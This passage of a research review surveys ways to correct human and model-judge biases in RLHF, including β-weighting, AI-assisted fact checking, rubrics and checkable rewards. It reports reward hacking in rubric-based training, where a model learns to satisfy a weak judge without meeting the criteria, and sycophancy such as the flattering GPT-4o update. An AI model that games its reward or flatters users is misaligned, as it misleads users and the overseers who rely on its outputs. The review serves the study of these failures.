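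Confirmation bias is different because the user dismisses more failures the more they already believe in an option. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it and a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, about 16 forced failures in a row distinguished the two roughly 95% of the time, though detecting a bias doesn't correct it. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would work for fixed biases such as the misremembered failures. They have not tested the method on people. They say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice and that developers should never fabricate outcomes.

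All of these methods assume that ratings express a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some do not, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion. Reinterpreting those answers would not help, so the researchers want developers to check for such ratings before deciding how to combine them all.

### Trusting some comparisons less than others

Changing β by the same factor for all comparisons does not correct a bias, because halving β and doubling every difference in reward leaves the predicted choices and the ranking of the answers unchanged. β can help only if it varies between comparisons.

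Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower β where the rater has probably made an error. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A comparison with a D of 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets 0.05, so at the start of training the second comparison affects the reward model about a twentieth as much as the first.

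The judge has to assess the chosen answer as well as the question. In a small test where β depended only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, the method also discounted raters who had avoided the bias, and it did no better than ordinary training.

For the main experiment, Horter and colleagues used questions for 29 of Malberg and colleagues' biases and reduced each question to a choice between the least biased and the most biased answer. They generated the preference labels themselves instead of having people rate the answers, usually with three labels favoring the biased answer for every one favoring the other. They trained a reward model on the labels, used it to train Mistral 7B, and tested Mistral on 2,900 new questions. Before this training, Mistral gave the less biased answer 42.4% of the time.

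| Share of labels favouring the biased answer | Less biased answers with β fixed at 1 | Less biased answers with β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With β fixed, when three-quarters of the labels favored the biased answer, the trained model almost never gave the other one, an extreme case of amplification. With β set for each comparison, the model ended up less biased than it began, even when five in six labels were wrong. Performance on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions barely changed. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%.

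This shows that the correction can work in a trained model, but only for artificial raters and questions with a known better answer. The gain also depended on how well the judge detected each bias. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but by no more than 1 point for the four it detected with under 55% accuracy. Some of the judge's scores were inverted, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to decide when to reverse them. This is the sign ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and only the labelled examples resolved it.

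After those reversals, the judge could pick out the more biased answer in 82% of pairs, so a simpler solution might have been to train on the judge's verdicts and ignore the raters. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β but not with this alternative.

Overruling people's stated choices risks paternalism. One defence is that the corrections apply only where decades of psychological experiments show that people choose less rationally. That is a good reason to discount a rater's judgement that two things together are more probable than one of them alone, but not a rater's taste for angry or flattering text, which isn't a reasoning error.

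### Changing how people rate

A developer can also try to collect better ratings. The simplest idea is to give raters more time, which assumes they make mistakes because they hurry. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check single sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini model. Raters were wrong about a quarter of the time, even though they could search the internet and spent more than two minutes per sentence on average, longer than Hosking and colleagues' raters typically spent on two whole answers.

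The researchers also built an AI system that searches for evidence, judges each sentence 50 times and reports how often its verdicts agree. They tested several ways of combining it with human raters on 1,918 sentences.

| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
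| The same, with people also seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

People helped because they made different mistakes from the AI. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, while the AI was right 60.5% of the time.

When raters saw the AI's verdict and confidence as well as the evidence, they relied on the AI too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would remove the benefit of having a human rater. Jain and colleagues also found that showing only evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice, and that the more leading kinds of help became harmful. They measured the accuracy of the ratings but did not train a model on them.

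Asking raters separate questions about accuracy and style assumes that they can judge the two independently. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study often couldn't, and an assertive tone led even those looking for factual errors to miss them. Having different people check the facts against evidence would probably help more. The developer would then have to decide how much weight to give each score, and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests that this choice can matter a lot.

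Using raters who did not write the prompt assumes that people are biased mainly about their own beliefs and conflicts. Flattery of somebody else did not sway the raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, but Sharma and colleagues' raters sometimes preferred a well-written defence of somebody else's misconception. Such raters also know less about what the user needs. A full test of Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about independent raters would have to compare models trained on those raters' judgements with models trained on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts.

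Raters can also give misleading labels because they misjudge what the model can do. In an example from *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a rater compares two routes for a vehicle, and the shorter one runs near a cliff. A perfect driver should take the shorter route, but the rater should choose the longer one if preferring the shorter would lead the trained system to drive off the cliff. The paper's simulations show that raters often do worse by assuming the system will act perfectly.

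*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes three experiments that tried to make people's choices fit a preference model, instead of adapting the model to people. The researchers showed participants quantities calculated from the model, taught them the model, or reworded the question. Better conformity makes the reward model's assumptions more accurate, but it does not show that the choices are closer to what participants wanted, because people can learn to follow a rule they would not endorse.

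### Written principles applied by a model

Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces raters' judgments about harm with a list of written principles, and a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to them. Quan Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that such a list works because it consists mainly of prohibitions. A prohibition can be checked with a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer contains instructions for making a weapon. It is harder to judge which of two answers is better, because that depends on the user, the purpose and the tone all at once, so raters fall back on signs such as agreement.

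The argument is plausible for weapons, but what counts as flattery is less clear. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to write as prohibitions. He credits Constitutional AI with making Claude less sycophantic than other models, but offers no new experiments. Sharma and colleagues found that the reward model used to train Claude 2 still sometimes scored agreeing with the user above correcting them.

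Developers also write a separate list of criteria, called a rubric, for each request. A judge model marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on medical and scientific questions. They trained one version with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three models from different companies, each more capable than the judges, then checked the judges' decisions.

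With the weak judge, the reward rose steeply, but the improvement measured by the three checkers was much smaller. Among the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous check, the share that all three checkers rejected grew during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The model was increasingly learning to satisfy the judge without satisfying the rubric. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

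A stronger judge could not make up for gaps in the rubric. Models that compared answers without a rubric preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the stronger judge. Training mostly improved completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. The trained model had learned to write longer answers with more claims, as it might have done to please hurried human raters.

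### Biases of model judges

A model judge's own preferences can become part of the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge that overrates only long answers trains the model to write longer ones, while one that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes testing for harmful bias by having a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers throughout training. If the gap between the two judges' scores grows, the model is probably learning to fit the training judge's biases. The gap may not reveal a bias that both judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

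The first broad measurements found severe biases. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models for six biases and found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. On average, people were less biased than the models. When the instructions falsely claimed that 85% of people believed one answer was better, ChatGPT chose that answer 86% of the time, people chose it 47% of the time, and GPT-4 never did. GPT-4 preferred its own answers in 78% of comparisons, though those answers may often have been better.

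Newer judges have lost some of these biases. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers that deserved a tie. It measured each bias as the share of cases in which a judge preferred the answer with a given trait, minus the share in which it preferred the other. Bias towards the first or second position was at most 0.04. The bias towards longer answers ranged from −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which preferred shorter ones, to 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B.

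The largest bias was towards formatting such as headings and bullet points, with scores from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This seems to conflict with *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where people liked lists about as much as models did. The studies used different texts, and two people judging 30 pairs is too small a sample to settle the question.

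*MM-JudgeBias* (2026), however, found that some models that judge images as well as text still change their verdicts when the answers are reordered. Answer length swayed them even more, and they tended to favour their own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls this self-preference particularly concerning because it can directly undermine an evaluation.

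Better instructions help some judges. The most effective method in Soumik's tests had the judge score several criteria, reason step by step, and then repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, with differing verdicts counted as a tie. This raised agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be due to chance. These figures don't cover models trained on the judges' scores. Agreement with people is also a flawed target for a method meant to remove human bias, because a judge could agree more often by copying raters' mistakes.

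### Rewards from checkable answers

A program can check a mathematics solution against a known answer or run code through a set of tests, so nobody needs to judge which attempt looks better. Mahmoud and colleagues describe training on rewards from such checks as highly effective in mathematics and coding. Of the corrections discussed here, this one has the best record in trained models. Cheng cites an experiment in which penalising wrong solutions, without rewarding right ones, matched standard methods on mathematics tests. Cheng presents this as evidence for prohibitions, but the method works only because a program can identify the wrong solutions.

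Most requests to a chatbot have no such check. A good answer to a medical question has to be relevant, complete, safe and clear as well as accurate, and a complaint about a sister-in-law has no single correct response. Checking facts one sentence at a time would extend the method to more ordinary text, but someone would still have to establish the facts. In Jain and colleagues' study, the "correct" labels came from other, more careful human raters.

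Checkable rewards also don't correct what a model learns from other reward signals. A model can solve every equation and still tell a user that a bad business plan is brilliant. OpenAI was already rewarding correct answers when it trained the GPT-4o update that flattered users.
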